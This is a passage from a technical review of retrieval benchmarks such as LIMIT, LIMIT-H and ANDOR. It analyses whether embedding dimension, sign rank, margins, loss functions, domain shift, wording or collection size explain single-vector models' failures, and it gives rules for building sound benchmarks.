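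Bracher then added one decoy, written by a language model, for each of the 46 relevant documents. Each decoy had to begin with the same three words as the original and mention all of its items without implying that the person likes them. For example, the original document about Olinda Posso lists hot chocolate among the things she likes. In the decoy, she likes to *imagine* herself as the architect of something surreal, and the items appear in the description. A script checked the wording, and Bracher checked the meaning by hand and replaced the few decoys that failed. The new test, LIMIT-H, has the same queries and answers as LIMIT.

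Four documents now mention each queried item, and two of them are correct. Choosing two of these four at random would give a recall@2 of 50%. Averaged over three versions with different verbs ("likes", "owns" and "touches"), BM25 fell from 85.7% to 24.9%, well below that level, because it tended to rank the decoys above the real answers. The best MINDER setup without specially prepared questions fell from 95.4% to 60.2%. Even this score overstates its understanding, because almost none of the strings that the generative systems produced occurred only in relevant documents. Bracher attributes their remaining success partly to chance.

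Snowflake Arctic L, the only single-vector model in this comparison, scored about 0.5% with or without the decoys. LIMIT-H is therefore a good test for systems that pass LIMIT, but it adds no information about those that already fail it. It also tests reading comprehension, which LIMIT excludes by design.

### Rules for building a similar test

LIMIT's strengths and weaknesses suggest five rules for anyone who wants to turn another theorem into a benchmark.

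- **Keep the language easy.** LIMIT uses one verb, one kind of sentence and one item per query, so a model has few ways to misunderstand it. Synonyms, negation and decoys belong in separate versions, where an author can measure what each of them costs.

- **Vary one size, and make it the one in the theorem.** LIMIT has two sizes that are easy to confuse. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) varied the size of the collection, and the recall@2 of a single-vector model based on Qwen3 fell from 16.0% with 46 documents to 2.5% with 5,000. But the extra documents are never relevant, and one additional dimension is enough to separate any number of them from the rest. The size that determines how many pairs a model must return is the number of relevant documents, and LIMIT's format makes that hard to increase. With 100 relevant documents there would be 4,950 pairs, and each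 person would need a list of 99 items, so the text would become harder along with the geometry. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) starts instead from a family of relevance matrices controlled by one number, m, and proves that the dimensions a single-vector model needs grow exponentially with m. An author who uses such a family doesn't have to guess which pattern is hard.

- **Establish what a careful person could score.** In LIMIT the answer should be 100%, since each answer is stated in the text. The evidence for this comes from the token-matching program and from Gemini, not from a trial with people. A person could manage the small version with patience, but would need a search function to get through 50,000 lists. For a task with longer reasoning, an author should have a few people try it, because a rule that seems obvious to its inventor may not be obvious to anyone else.

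- **Include a system that the theorem does not cover, as similar as possible to the ones it does.** BM25 shows that LIMIT is solvable, but it differs from an embedding model in almost every way. Clavié and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They took Contriever, a single-vector model with a recall@100 of 5.3% on LIMIT, and left its weights unchanged. Instead of combining its outputs for all the tokens into one vector, they translated each output into a few features from a set of 32,768 and let BM25 treat the features as words. Recall@100 rose to 73.0%. Contriever's token outputs evidently contained much of the information needed to answer the queries, and the usual single-vector score failed to use it. This doesn't prove that no single vector could have held the information, but it rules out the idea that the network simply couldn't read the lists.

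- **Publish a version that blocks the obvious shortcut.** The author knows how the generator works and can usually write the program that reverses it in an afternoon. If that program scores 100%, other systems may be succeeding in the same way, and their scores on the original test can't show whether they are. The blocked version needs its own solver too. BM25 can no longer fill that role once the synonyms are in place, so an author would have to show that some other system, such as a cross-encoder, still gets the answers right.

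## Checking that the theorem applies to the finished test

Weller and colleagues originally paired LIMIT with a theorem about how many dimensions a relevance matrix can require, but nobody had worked out what the theorem implies for LIMIT's own matrix. When embedding models failed the test, a shortage of dimensions looked like the reason, even though LIMIT's matrix needs four dimensions and the smallest model in the comparison has 1,024.

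### Sign rank

The 2025 theorem relies on a quantity called sign rank. The ordinary rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which all its rows can be built by scaling and adding. The sign rank of a relevance matrix is the lowest rank of any matrix that has a positive number in place of every 1 and a negative number in place of every 0.

For the three documents about Ada, Ben and Cleo, the signs are:

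| Query | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who likes apples? | + | + | − |
| Who likes figs? | + | − | + |
| Who likes plums? | − | + | + |

This matrix has rank 3 when its entries are +1 and −1. Replacing every +1 with 0.5 makes the three rows add up to zero, so each row follows from the other two and the rank is 2. No matrix with these signs can have rank 1, because its rows would all be multiples of a single row, and no two of these rows have the same signs or exactly opposite ones. The sign rank is therefore 2. The documents also received scores of 0.5 and −1 when they were spaced around a circle.

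Sign rank matters for retrieval because the scores of all queries against all documents form a matrix too. If the vectors have d dimensions, that matrix has rank at most d. When the ranking is correct, each query has a cut-off above the scores of its irrelevant documents and below those of its relevant ones. Subtracting each query's cut-off from its row makes the relevant entries positive and the irrelevant ones negative, and raises the rank by at most one. The sign rank is therefore at most d + 1. Conversely, any matrix of rank r with the right signs splits into query and document vectors with r dimensions that rank everything correctly. So the number of dimensions required is either the sign rank or one less.

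This theorem is sound, but it gives no number until someone finds the sign rank of a particular matrix, which can be very high. Weller and colleagues suggested that too few dimensions might explain the low scores on LIMIT, but that would make sense only if LIMIT's matrix had a very high sign rank.

### Four dimensions for any pair

In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) pointed out that, by an existing theorem, the sign rank is at most 2k + 1 if no query has more than k relevant documents, however large the collection. LIMIT has two relevant documents per query, so five dimensions are enough. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) traces the theorem to a 1985 paper by Alon, Frankl and Rödl. In *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, Wang,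 Yin and colleagues (ICML 2026) also showed that the number of dimensions needed depends on k and not on the size of the collection, whether a system compares vectors by dot product, distance or cosine.

The construction is simple enough to work through by hand. Number the documents and give document t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). A query for documents a and b needs a score that is highest at t = a and t = b, and −(t − a)²(t − b)² is such a score. It is zero for the two relevant documents and negative for all the others. Multiplied out, it becomes

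−t⁴ + 2(a + b)t³ − ((a + b)² + 2ab)t² + 2ab(a + b)t − a²b²

The last term is the same for every document, so dropping it does not change the ranking. The remaining terms equal the dot product of the document's vector with the query vector (2ab(a + b), −(a + b)² − 2ab, 2(a + b), −1).

For documents 3 and 7, the query vector is (420, −142, 20, −1), and it gives these scores:

| Document | Vector | Score |
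|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 4, 8, 16) | 416 |
| **3** | (3, 9, 27, 81) | **441** |
| 4 | (4, 16, 64, 256) | 432 |
| 5 | (5, 25, 125, 625) | 425 |
| 6 | (6, 36, 216, 1,296) | 432 |
| **7** | (7, 49, 343, 2,401) | **441** |
| 8 | (8, 64, 512, 4,096) | 416 |
| 46 | (46, 2,116, 97,336, 4,477,456) | −2,811,888 |

The same method works for every pair, and four coordinates are enough however many documents the collection holds. For sets of k documents, the method uses 2k powers of t, one per coordinate. In exact arithmetic, 1,024 dimensions are therefore enough to retrieve any set of up to 512 documents from a collection of any size.

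This construction needs at least four dimensions. Its points are the corners of a cyclic polytope, a shape that *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) credits to the mathematician David Gale. In four dimensions, an edge joins every pair of its corners, but no three-dimensional solid with five or more corners has this property. Bangachev and colleagues give a matching result for retrieval. The sign rank is exactly 2k + 1 when a collection of at least 3k + 1 documents has a query for every set of k. LIMIT leaves out only 35 of the 1,035 possible pairs, too few to lower its sign rank below 5. A shortage of dimensions could therefore make failure on LIMIT unavoidable only for vectors with three dimensions or fewer.

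### How small the gap becomes

This arrangement can also work in embedding models that scale every vector to length one, as most do. Scaling shrinks long vectors far more than short ones, which could change the ranking. The two relevant documents still rank first if each document gets a fifth coordinate of 1 and the query gets the missing term, −a²b². The relevant documents then score exactly zero and the others score below zero, and this stays true after scaling because dividing a score by a length doesn't change its sign.

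However, the gaps between the scores of correct and wrong documents become tiny. When documents 3 and 7 are correct, the best-scoring wrong document is number 8, which scores about 0.00001 lower than they do. When documents 44 and 46 are correct, document 45 scores only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ lower. Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, so rounding would erase that difference. Bangachev and colleagues widen the gaps by spacing the documents evenly between −1 and 1. They prove that every score then lies more than (2n)⁻²ᵏ(2k)^(−1/4) from the cut-off. For 46 documents, this guarantees a distance of only about 10⁻⁸.

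Small gaps also cause trouble in practice. Search companies often quantize vectors, storing each number in fewer bits to save space. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) measured how often this reverses the order of two items, averaged over four collections of text and image vectors. With one bit per number, the order changed in 35.9% of all comparisons. In the fifth of comparisons with the smallest gaps, it changed in 47.1%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With four bits, the figures were 2.1% and 10.1%.

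Sign rank therefore shows whether a correct ranking exists, but not whether it would stay correct after rounding. A fair test of the dimensional explanation has to require a reasonable gap.

LIMIT passes that test easily, because a sturdier arrangement needs only 47 dimensions. Each of the 46 relevant documents has its own axis, and the other 49,954 documents share a 47th. The query for a pair points halfway between the axes of its two documents, so both score 0.71 and every other document scores zero. The smallest model tested has more than 20 times that many dimensions.

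### A theorem that requires a margin

The version of the LIMIT paper that appeared at ICLR in 2026 no longer relies on sign rank. It uses the lower bound introduced earlier for retrieving every set of k documents with a margin γ, which is half the gap between relevant and irrelevant scores:

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof packs balls into a larger ball:

1. Take two different sets of k documents, S and T, with queries u and w. Because the sets are the same size, S contains some document i that is not in T, and T contains some document j that is not in S.
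2. Query u scores i at least 2γ above j, and query w scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding the two inequalities shows that the dot product of u − w with the difference between the two document vectors is at least 4γ.
3. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. The document vectors have length one, so their difference has length 2 at most. The queries u and w must therefore be at least 2γ apart.
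4. Balls of radius γ around all the queries do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ.
5. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius. The larger ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of the small ones, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

The proof counts only the sets that have a query, so it still holds when some sets have none. For a benchmark whose queries have M different answer sets, all of size k, the bound is ln M / ln(1 + 1/γ), and M cannot exceed the number of queries.

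LIMIT has 1,000 queries, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91. At the typical γ of 0.1, the denominator is 2.40. Dividing 6.91 by 2.40 gives 2.9, so the theorem requires at least three dimensions, one fewer than LIMIT needs with no margin.

A larger margin raises the bound, but geometry limits the margin. Wang and colleagues calculate that the widest possible gap between relevant and irrelevant scores, for all sets of k out of n documents, is n / √(k(n − 1)(n − k)), which is 0.731 for pairs out of 46. The margin γ is half this gap, or 0.366, so the bound is 5.2, which rounds up to six dimensions. Using the whole gap for γ would wrongly give nine.

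Bangachev and colleagues define the margin in another way, as the distance from a cut-off to the scores on either side. This margin equals γ when the cut-off can take any value. They usually fix the cut-off at zero, which may require an extra dimension and can reduce the margin by up to half.

| Requirement for LIMIT | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Correct ranking with any gap, however small | 4 |
| Margin theorem at γ = 0.1 | at least 3 |
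| Margin theorem at γ = 0.366, about the largest possible | at least 6 |
| One axis per relevant document, γ about 0.35 | 47 are enough |
| Vectors of the single-vector models tested | 1,024 to 4,096 |

The new theorem has a more general problem as an explanation for benchmark scores. Since γ cannot exceed 1, the bound is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of queries, so it can never require more than 10 dimensions for 1,000 queries or 20 for a million. A benchmark would need about 10³⁰⁸ queries before the theorem could rule out a perfect score for a model with 1,024 dimensions. Weller and colleagues get requirements of thousands of dimensions by counting every set of documents that someone could conceivably ask for, which is more sets than any test could cover.

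### Best margins and limited precision

Bangachev and colleagues ask the opposite question, which is why vectors with about 1,000 dimensions work so well for searching billions of items. They assume that every set of k of the n documents must be retrievable. The margin then cannot be much larger than 1/(2√k), however many dimensions are available. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for a margin of that order.

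They show that this many dimensions is sufficient by projecting vectors that achieve the best margin in a high-dimensional space onto a random lower-dimensional one, and proving that the documents stay far enough apart for suitable queries to exist. They show that this many dimensions is necessary with another packing argument, using combinations of document vectors in place of the queries. This gives a stronger bound than Weller and colleagues' bound, which is too low by a factor of about log k at the best margin.

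The result is reassuring for search engines because a logarithm grows slowly. When a collection grows from a million documents to a billion, the number of dimensions needed to retrieve every pair with the best margin rises by only about half. The theorem doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so it doesn't determine the exact number of dimensions for a particular benchmark.

These results assume that vectors can hold exact numbers. Okajima and Yoshida (2026) examine limited precision in *What Limits Does Quantization Place on Dense Top-k Retrieval?* With limited precision, a fixed number of dimensions no longer works for collections of every size. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can take at most 2^(bd) different values, and two documents with the same vector always get the same score. If every set of k documents must be retrievable, each of the n documents needs its own vector,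 so bd must be at least log₂ n.

For LIMIT's 46 relevant documents, that minimum is six bits in total. A model that stored 1,024 numbers at one bit each would have 1,024 bits. Ranking the documents correctly takes more than the minimum, but this counting argument is no reason to blame precision for the failures on LIMIT.

### The case for the original explanation

Weller and colleagues call their result an "extreme lower bound", since a real encoder has to learn by gradient descent, work from text and handle new queries. They never claimed that the minimum would be enough for real models.

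Their evidence comes from free embeddings, which are vectors they optimized directly on the correct answers, without any text. They added documents until the optimized vectors could no longer retrieve every pair. Retrieving every pair from 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, while the theorem's lower bound is only four, so the true requirement seemed to be at least 4.5 times the bound. They expect embeddings of real text to need even more dimensions.

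Even so, the multiple would have to be about 170 to explain the results on LIMIT, because the highest estimate is six dimensions and the smallest model has 1,024. A multiple of 4.5 gives only 27 dimensions. Extrapolating from their own experiment, Weller and colleagues estimate that 1,024 dimensions could handle every pair from four million documents.

The multiple of 4.5 also depends on how the vectors are optimized. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, a common loss function (the quantity minimized in training). Bangachev and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with both InfoNCE and a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no decision. InfoNCE again needed more dimensions as the collection grew, but the sigmoid loss worked with close to the theoretical minimum of five, almost regardless of the number of documents. (The minimum is five here rather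 than four because they fix the cut-off at zero.) Much of the apparent need for extra dimensions therefore came from the loss function.

Handling new queries is a more serious requirement, which an arrangement built from the answer key can't meet, but S and colleagues describe one that can. It gives each item that people might like its own axis, represents a document as the sum of the axes for its items, and represents a query as the axis of the item it mentions. The dot product is then 1 if the document contains the item and 0 if it doesn't. This works for any new lists and queries that use the same items. LIMIT has 1,850 items, so the arrangement needs 1,850 dimensions, and five of the six single-vector models have more than that. They also prove that fewer dimensions can be enough if the items have nearly perpendicular directions, although this reduces the number needed only when the lists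 are short compared with the number of items.

Weller and colleagues' warning about larger tasks is better supported. At γ = 0.1, a system that can return any 100 documents out of 10 billion needs at least 809 dimensions, and one that can return any 1,000 out of 100 billion needs at least 8,098. Companies usually shorten or compress the vectors they use for web search to fewer than 1,000 dimensions. As people give search systems more complicated instructions, they will ask for combinations of documents that have little in common, and such a system could eventually run out of dimensions. But this forecast is about other tasks, so it can't explain why a model with 4,096 dimensions fails on a query like "Who likes apples?"

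If the remaining difficulty comes from training on text with gradient descent, it is a problem of learnability. Better training might solve it, and neither version of the theorem rules that out.

### ANDOR, and a theorem about a different kind of limit

A natural response is to start from relevance patterns that actually require long vectors. Researchers at Microsoft Research India tried this with ANDOR, the benchmark introduced in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*. They wanted a task that multi-vector models can represent compactly and single-vector models cannot.

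*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) considers documents represented by up to m vectors each. It proves that for single vectors to reproduce all the multi-vector scores to within an error ε, their number of dimensions must be at least (ε²m) raised to a power that grows like 1/ε. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds* (Jayaram et al., 2026) then raises the exponent nearly to 1/ε², which brings the bound close to the number of dimensions a known method needs.

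But search engines only need to put the right documents first, which can be much easier than reproducing scores. In Jayaram's hard example, a document is relevant if it meets at least one of a query's conditions. A single vector can add up the conditions a document meets, and any total above zero means the document is relevant. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* uses this idea to rank Jayaram's example correctly with single vectors of modest length.

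The new proof therefore uses a different rule, in which a document must meet several conditions and each condition can be met in several ways. Suppose a shopper wants something in black or brown, made of denim or satin. Counting the matching words fails here because a black and brown cotton shirt matches two of the four, as does a black denim jacket, but only the jacket fits the request. A multi-vector model can use one query vector for the color and one for the material. It counts only the best match in the document for each vector, so a second matching color adds nothing to the score. The jacket gets the full score for both conditions, and the shirt for only one.

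This example shows only that one simple method fails, but the theorem covers every possible single-vector method. With m conditions, each of which can be met in 4m² ways, the number of dimensions that single vectors need grows exponentially with m. Multi-vector representations need a total size proportional to m⁶ and leave a gap of 1/(2m²) between relevant and irrelevant documents.

ANDOR presents the rule as a shopping task. It has 50,000 product descriptions and 20 categories, such as color and material, with 20 possible values each. Each of the 1,000 test queries lists seven to nine categories and allows several values for each, from 3.5 on average in the easiest version to 11.5 in the hardest. A product must have an allowed value in every listed category, and exactly two products satisfy each query. To prevent models from succeeding with rough matches, 26,780 of the other products satisfy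 all but one of the categories in some query, and another 12,000 miss two or three.

Multi-vector models did much better. With no training on the task, GTE-ModernColBERT had a recall@2 81% higher than that of Cohere Embed v4, the best single-vector model in that comparison. After it was trained on 800 similar queries, its recall@2 was about double that of two single-vector models trained on the same queries. In the easiest version, its recall@100 reached roughly 89% to 93%.

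The most careful comparison used Jina Embeddings v4, a network that can produce either a single vector or multiple vectors. After the researchers trained both kinds of output together, the multi-vector output had 105% higher recall@2 and 62% higher recall@100. They call this their strongest evidence of a fundamental gap in what the two kinds of representation can express. The comparison rules out differences in the underlying network, but the outputs still differ in size. The single vector has 2,048 numbers, while the multi-vector output has 128 for every token, or 12,800 for a description of 100 tokens.

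The exponential theorem probably doesn't explain these scores. For m conditions, its proof uses a collection of every possible string of N bits, where N is 17⁶ × 4m³. With two conditions, N is about 772 million, so the collection has 2 to the power of 772 million documents. A query with eight conditions would also need 256 alternatives for each condition, but ANDOR's categories have only 20 values. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in the exponent either. Even if the requirement were simply 2ᵐ, nine conditions would need 512 dimensions, and every single-vector model tested has at least 1,024.

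*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* acknowledges that ANDOR is not the example from its proof, and that five dimensions are enough for test queries with two relevant products each. In fact, two dimensions are enough, because each of the 2,000 correct products answers only one query. Both products for a query can therefore share a point on a circle, with all the remaining products at one other point, and each query can point directly at its own pair. With 1,001 dimensions, every pair can have its own axis, and the gap widens to 1.

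The pattern of scores also suggests that the theorem does not explain why they fall. Across ANDOR's nine versions, the queries accept more and more values per category, but each query keeps the same two correct products. The relevance matrix is therefore the same in all nine versions, as is the number of dimensions it requires. Every model still does worse as the queries get longer, so something other than the matrix must be making the task harder.

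The researchers reply that an arrangement based on the answer key doesn't help a model that has to work from text. Weller and colleagues could defend LIMIT the same way, but the defense is stronger for ANDOR. In LIMIT, 1,850 dimensions, one per item, are enough to cover all possible lists and queries. Nobody has published a comparable figure for every query and product that ANDOR's 20 categories allow. That figure may well exceed the length of current embeddings, and calculating it would show whether ANDOR comes near a real limit.

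### A calculation to do before publishing

Checking the answer key alone could have exposed these problems in both benchmarks before any model was run. For a retrieval benchmark, the check has five steps.

1. **Count the queries and relevant documents.** A correct ranking never requires more dimensions than the smallest of three numbers: the number of queries plus one, the number of documents relevant to at least one query plus one, and twice the largest number of relevant documents for any query. For LIMIT, these are 1,001, 47 and 4. To make failure unavoidable for a model with 1,024 dimensions, some query would need more than 512 relevant documents, and even that might not be enough.

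2. **Add a realistic margin.** Measure the gaps between relevant and irrelevant scores in the models to be tested, and state whether the margin is the whole gap or half of it. Then use the number of different answer sets in the finished test, not the number that the collection could produce. If the result is below the models' dimensions, the theorem does not rule out a perfect score.

3. **Fit vectors directly to the answers.** Use the same number of dimensions as the smallest model and try more than one loss function. If the optimization succeeds, the vectors themselves prove that there are enough dimensions. If it fails, the question stays open, because InfoNCE failed in dimensions where the sigmoid loss succeeded.

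4. **Put real numbers into asymptotic results.** A phrase such as "exponential in m" is no use for a test with m = 8 unless the constants are known. If they aren't, the author should describe the benchmark as inspired by the theorem and shouldn't attribute failures to it.

5. **Repeat the calculation for everything a model might be asked.** A model has to handle unseen queries, so the full range of possible inputs may require more dimensions than the answer key. If this larger figure is the reason for expecting failure, the author should prove it and publish it with the test, along with the number of dimensions at which the failures should stop. Other researchers can then train models on either side of that number and see whether the prediction holds.

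## Finding out why models fail

Four-dimensional vectors are enough to represent LIMIT's answer key, yet single-vector models with 4,096 dimensions find at most 3% of the correct documents in their top two results. One possible explanation is that the vectors are still too short for gradient descent to find a good arrangement. The models may never have trained on documents that are long lists of likes, or the wording of the items may confuse them. The 49,954 irrelevant documents may crowd out the two correct ones. Or the document vectors may be good enough, but the model may turn new queries into the wrong vectors. Each explanation implies that a different change will raise the score, so researchers can test them by making one change at a time.

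### Too few dimensions

The free-embedding experiment by Weller and colleagues fits vectors directly to the answers, without using any text. Twelve dimensions were enough to retrieve every pair from 46 documents. Across the dimensions tested, the largest number of documents for which every pair could be retrieved closely followed the curve −10.5 + 4.03d + 0.052d² + 0.0037d³, where d is the number of dimensions. Extended far beyond the tested range, the curve gives 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. Weller and colleagues conclude that even the longest embeddings cannot cover every combination in a web-scale collection. However, the curve's last term contributes only about 6 of the 52 documents it predicts at 12 dimensions, but more than 99% of the total at 4,096, so a small error in the fit would change the forecast a great deal.

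The curve also depends on the optimizer as much as on the geometry. In an early version of their paper, Wang and colleagues let the optimizer move only the document vectors and fixed each query vector as the average of its relevant documents' vectors. Any solution under this constraint also solves the original problem, so the original problem can't need more dimensions. But in these constrained runs, the number of dimensions grew only logarithmically with the number of documents, much more slowly than the cubic curve implies. The optimizer that could also move the query vectors did worse, so it missed solutions that existed.

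The loss function matters too. Bangachev and colleagues compared the sigmoid loss with the InfoNCE loss that Weller and colleagues had used. On collections of 20 to 240 documents, the number of dimensions needed stayed close to five with the sigmoid loss, but not with InfoNCE. A plausible reason is how InfoNCE treats queries with two correct answers.

InfoNCE turns a query's scores into shares that add up to 1 and rewards a large share for the relevant documents. This works well when a query has one correct answer, but two correct answers have to split the total. In the version that Bangachev and colleagues analyze, each relevant document counts separately, so the best possible result is half each. If both documents rank above all others but their scores differ, the loss grows without limit as training magnifies the differences between scores, so a correct ranking can have a very high loss.

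The formula that Weller and colleagues print has the opposite weakness, because it adds the relevant documents' shares together before measuring the loss. Suppose two relevant documents have shares of 98% and 0.5%, and a wrong document has 1.5%. The loss is close to zero even though the wrong document outranks a relevant one. The sigmoid loss avoids both problems by treating every query-document pair separately. Bangachev and colleagues prove that once the total loss falls below ln 2, or about 0.69, every relevant document scores above the cut-off and every other document below it. They tested only free vectors, so we don't yet know whether the sigmoid loss would also help a model that reads text.

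Results from simple methods that take text as input are also evidence against the dimensional explanation. Wang and colleagues report that basic embedding methods can overfit LIMIT and beat the published scores of single-vector language models. The figures below come from Papernotes' *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, a machine-written summary of the paper, so they are less certain than that claim. One untrained method gives each token a fixed random vector and adds up the vectors in a text. With 4,096 dimensions, it reaches a recall@2 of 26.75% on the full version, against 3.0% for Promptriever with the same number of dimensions. With a tokenizer handmade for the task, it gets 100% on the small version, where Promptriever gets 54.3%.

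Vector length may still affect real models. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) varies the length in a controlled way, from below the width of the network's internal layers to above it. This measures the effect more cleanly than shortening a finished model's vectors. Running LIMIT on such a series of models would show how much length matters when little else changes.

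### Unfamiliar data

Real documents seldom list 48 unrelated things that one person likes, so embedding models may have been trained on few texts like this. If this mismatch, called domain shift, causes the failures, then training a model further on similar lists (fine-tuning) should raise its score. Weller and colleagues tried this and concluded that domain shift was not the problem, but S and colleagues also tried it and found domain shift to be a major cause.

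Weller and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-embed-large on synthetic examples that used none of the items in the test queries. Recall@10 rose from near zero to at most 2.8%. When they trained the same model on the test queries, it learned the task, though not perfectly with 64 dimensions. They reasoned that if domain shift had caused the failure, training on similar data would have fixed it, so the task itself had to be hard.

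S and colleagues raised the recall@10 of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a model with 1,024 dimensions, from about 1% to 40% by fine-tuning it. They trained it on 848 queries about other items in LIMIT's vocabulary, pairing each query with its two correct documents and 30 random wrong ones. But they used the same 50,000 LIMIT documents for training and testing.

Sharing the documents lets a model learn the shortcut of ranking the same 46 relevant documents first for every query. If it ranked them in random order, it would score 4.3% at recall@2, 21.7% at recall@10 and 100% at recall@50 without matching a single item. The table compares this baseline with the fine-tuning results for single-vector models on LIMIT, with all scores in percentages.

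| Model | Training queries | Recall@2 | Recall@10 | Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing among the 46 documents | none | 4.3 | 21.7 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | none | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 848 about other items | 12.5 | 39.7 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 800 from LIMIT, tested on the other 200 | 4.8 | 18.0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | LIMIT's 1,000, with new documents | 18.8 | 38.9 | 73.9 |
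| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | two-item queries, with LIMIT's documents | 28.4 | 57.1 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 700 from LIMIT, tested on the other 300 | 6.8 | – | – |
| ModernBERT-embed-large | synthetic, about other items | – | up to 2.8 | – |

The perfect recall@50 after training on 848 queries strongly suggests that the model had learned which 46 documents mattered. That by itself would account for about half of the 40%. When S and colleagues instead trained on 800 of LIMIT's queries and tested on the remaining 200, the model did no better than the guessing baseline. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues used a similar split and a larger model in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* and scored 6.8%, only slightly above that baseline. Weller and colleagues' model scored far below the baseline at recall@10, so it had evidently not learned which documents mattered.

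The run with 848 queries beat guessing, with a recall@2 of 12.5%, but this is less impressive than it looks. Without fine-tuning, Snowflake Arctic L, which also has 1,024 dimensions, gets 19.4% on the small version of LIMIT, which leaves out the 49,954 irrelevant documents. Fine-tuning may therefore have mainly taught Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to rank those documents lower.

What the model learned from fine-tuning on LIMIT did not carry over to other items either. S and colleagues built a variant called Atomic LIMIT, which replaces the items with different nouns. The fine-tuned model scored zero on it, even at recall@100, where the original model had scored 7.1%.

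Better evidence for domain shift comes from a training set in which each query names two items and a document is relevant if it contains either. Training on this set raised recall@2 on Atomic LIMIT from 2.2% to 21.7%. A model that knew only which 46 documents are ever relevant, and guessed among them, would score just 4.3%, so the trained model must have become better at matching items, including items not in its training list.

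The two groups' numbers are therefore compatible, but each group drew too strong a conclusion. Weller and colleagues showed that one training method failed on one model, which doesn't rule out domain shift. S and colleagues showed that suitable training helps, but their best single-vector model still missed more than 70% of the correct documents at recall@2, even after training on LIMIT's own documents.

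GTE-ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model, learned the task easily from the same data. Its recall@10 rose from about 40% to 98%, according to the introduction of S and colleagues' paper, or to 100%, according to the results table. The table also shows recall@2 rising from 27.4% to 100%, and a score of 99.9% on Atomic LIMIT. The training examples evidently contained enough information to learn the rule.

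Fine-tuning made the single-vector model worse at ordinary search. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web-search questions and passages, its recall@100 fell from 63.1% to 38.1%. S and colleagues describe this as a drop of more than 40%, though their figures give 39.7%. The two-item training, which helped most on LIMIT, caused a larger drop of 64%. GTE-ModernColBERT's recall fell only about 1%, from 83.0% to 82.0%.

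S and colleagues take the difference as a sign of fundamental limitations in single-vector models, but the training method could also explain it. Developers often mix some older examples into the new training data to prevent this kind of forgetting, and S and colleagues don't report any run that did this.

### Wording

Many of LIMIT's items consist of several tokens, and some share words, such as "iced tea" and "black tea". Atomic LIMIT tests whether this matters by using only nouns that the model processes as single tokens. S and colleagues also avoided items with similar meanings as far as they could.

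The change raised the single-vector model's recall@10 only from about 1% to 3%. The multi-vector model, GTE-ModernColBERT, was not fine-tuned in this comparison, and its recall@2 rose from 27.4% to 96.8%. So the wording explains most of the multi-vector model's errors but very few of the single-vector model's. Because Atomic LIMIT removes shared tokens and similar meanings together, it doesn't show which caused more errors.

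The angles between item vectors help explain the difference. In a multi-vector model, a document about black tea can get a high score for iced tea if the two drinks' vectors are close. Before fine-tuning, GTE-ModernColBERT's vectors for the two drinks were only 16° apart, and even those for "feta cheese" and "wrestling" were 20° apart. Fine-tuning widened the angles to 59° and 62°.

In the single-vector model, fine-tuning had no consistent effect. It widened the angle between the two kinds of tea from 33° to 47°, but narrowed the angle between feta cheese and wrestling from 62° to 45°. S and colleagues list only four selected pairs, so this is an illustration rather than a measurement of the whole vocabulary.

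### Collection size

Any difference between a model's scores on the small and full versions of LIMIT comes from the 49,954 extra documents. These documents lower Promptriever's recall@2 from 54.3% to 3.0% and GTE-ModernColBERT's from 83.5% to 23.1%.

Irrelevant documents vary in score because some have vectors that happen to point slightly toward the query's and others slightly away from it. S and colleagues found that these scores roughly follow a bell curve. In a larger collection, more irrelevant documents land in the upper tail, where they can outscore a correct document.

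A simple model by S and colleagues shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Each item gets a random direction in d dimensions, a document's vector is the sum of its items scaled to length one, and the query is the vector of a single item. LIMIT's documents have 48 items, so a relevant document scores 1/√48, or 0.144, on average. Irrelevant documents score zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d.

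With 256 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.0625, so the average relevant document scores 2.3 standard deviations above the average irrelevant one. About 1% of irrelevant documents score higher than that. This is less than one document in the small version, which has 44 irrelevant documents per query, but about 520 in the full version, enough to push the relevant documents out of the first 100 results.

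Longer vectors reduce this noise. With 1,024 dimensions, the average relevant document is 4.6 standard deviations above the rest, and the expected number of irrelevant documents above it is 0.1, even in the full version. This may partly explain why scores rose with vector length in the original LIMIT tests, even though the answer key needs so few dimensions. Real models do much worse. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B also has 1,024 dimensions, but it finds less than 1% of the correct documents at recall@2, so its vectors separate the lists much less well than random directions would.

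Multi-vector models suffer less because a document doesn't have to fit all its items into one vector. S and colleagues estimate that the gap between relevant and irrelevant scores, measured in standard deviations, shrinks by a factor proportional to √(ln n) for a document with n items, compared with √n for single-vector models. For 48 items, these factors are about 2 and 7. The estimate for multi-vector models is approximate and leaves out constant factors, so it predicts the direction of the difference better than its size.

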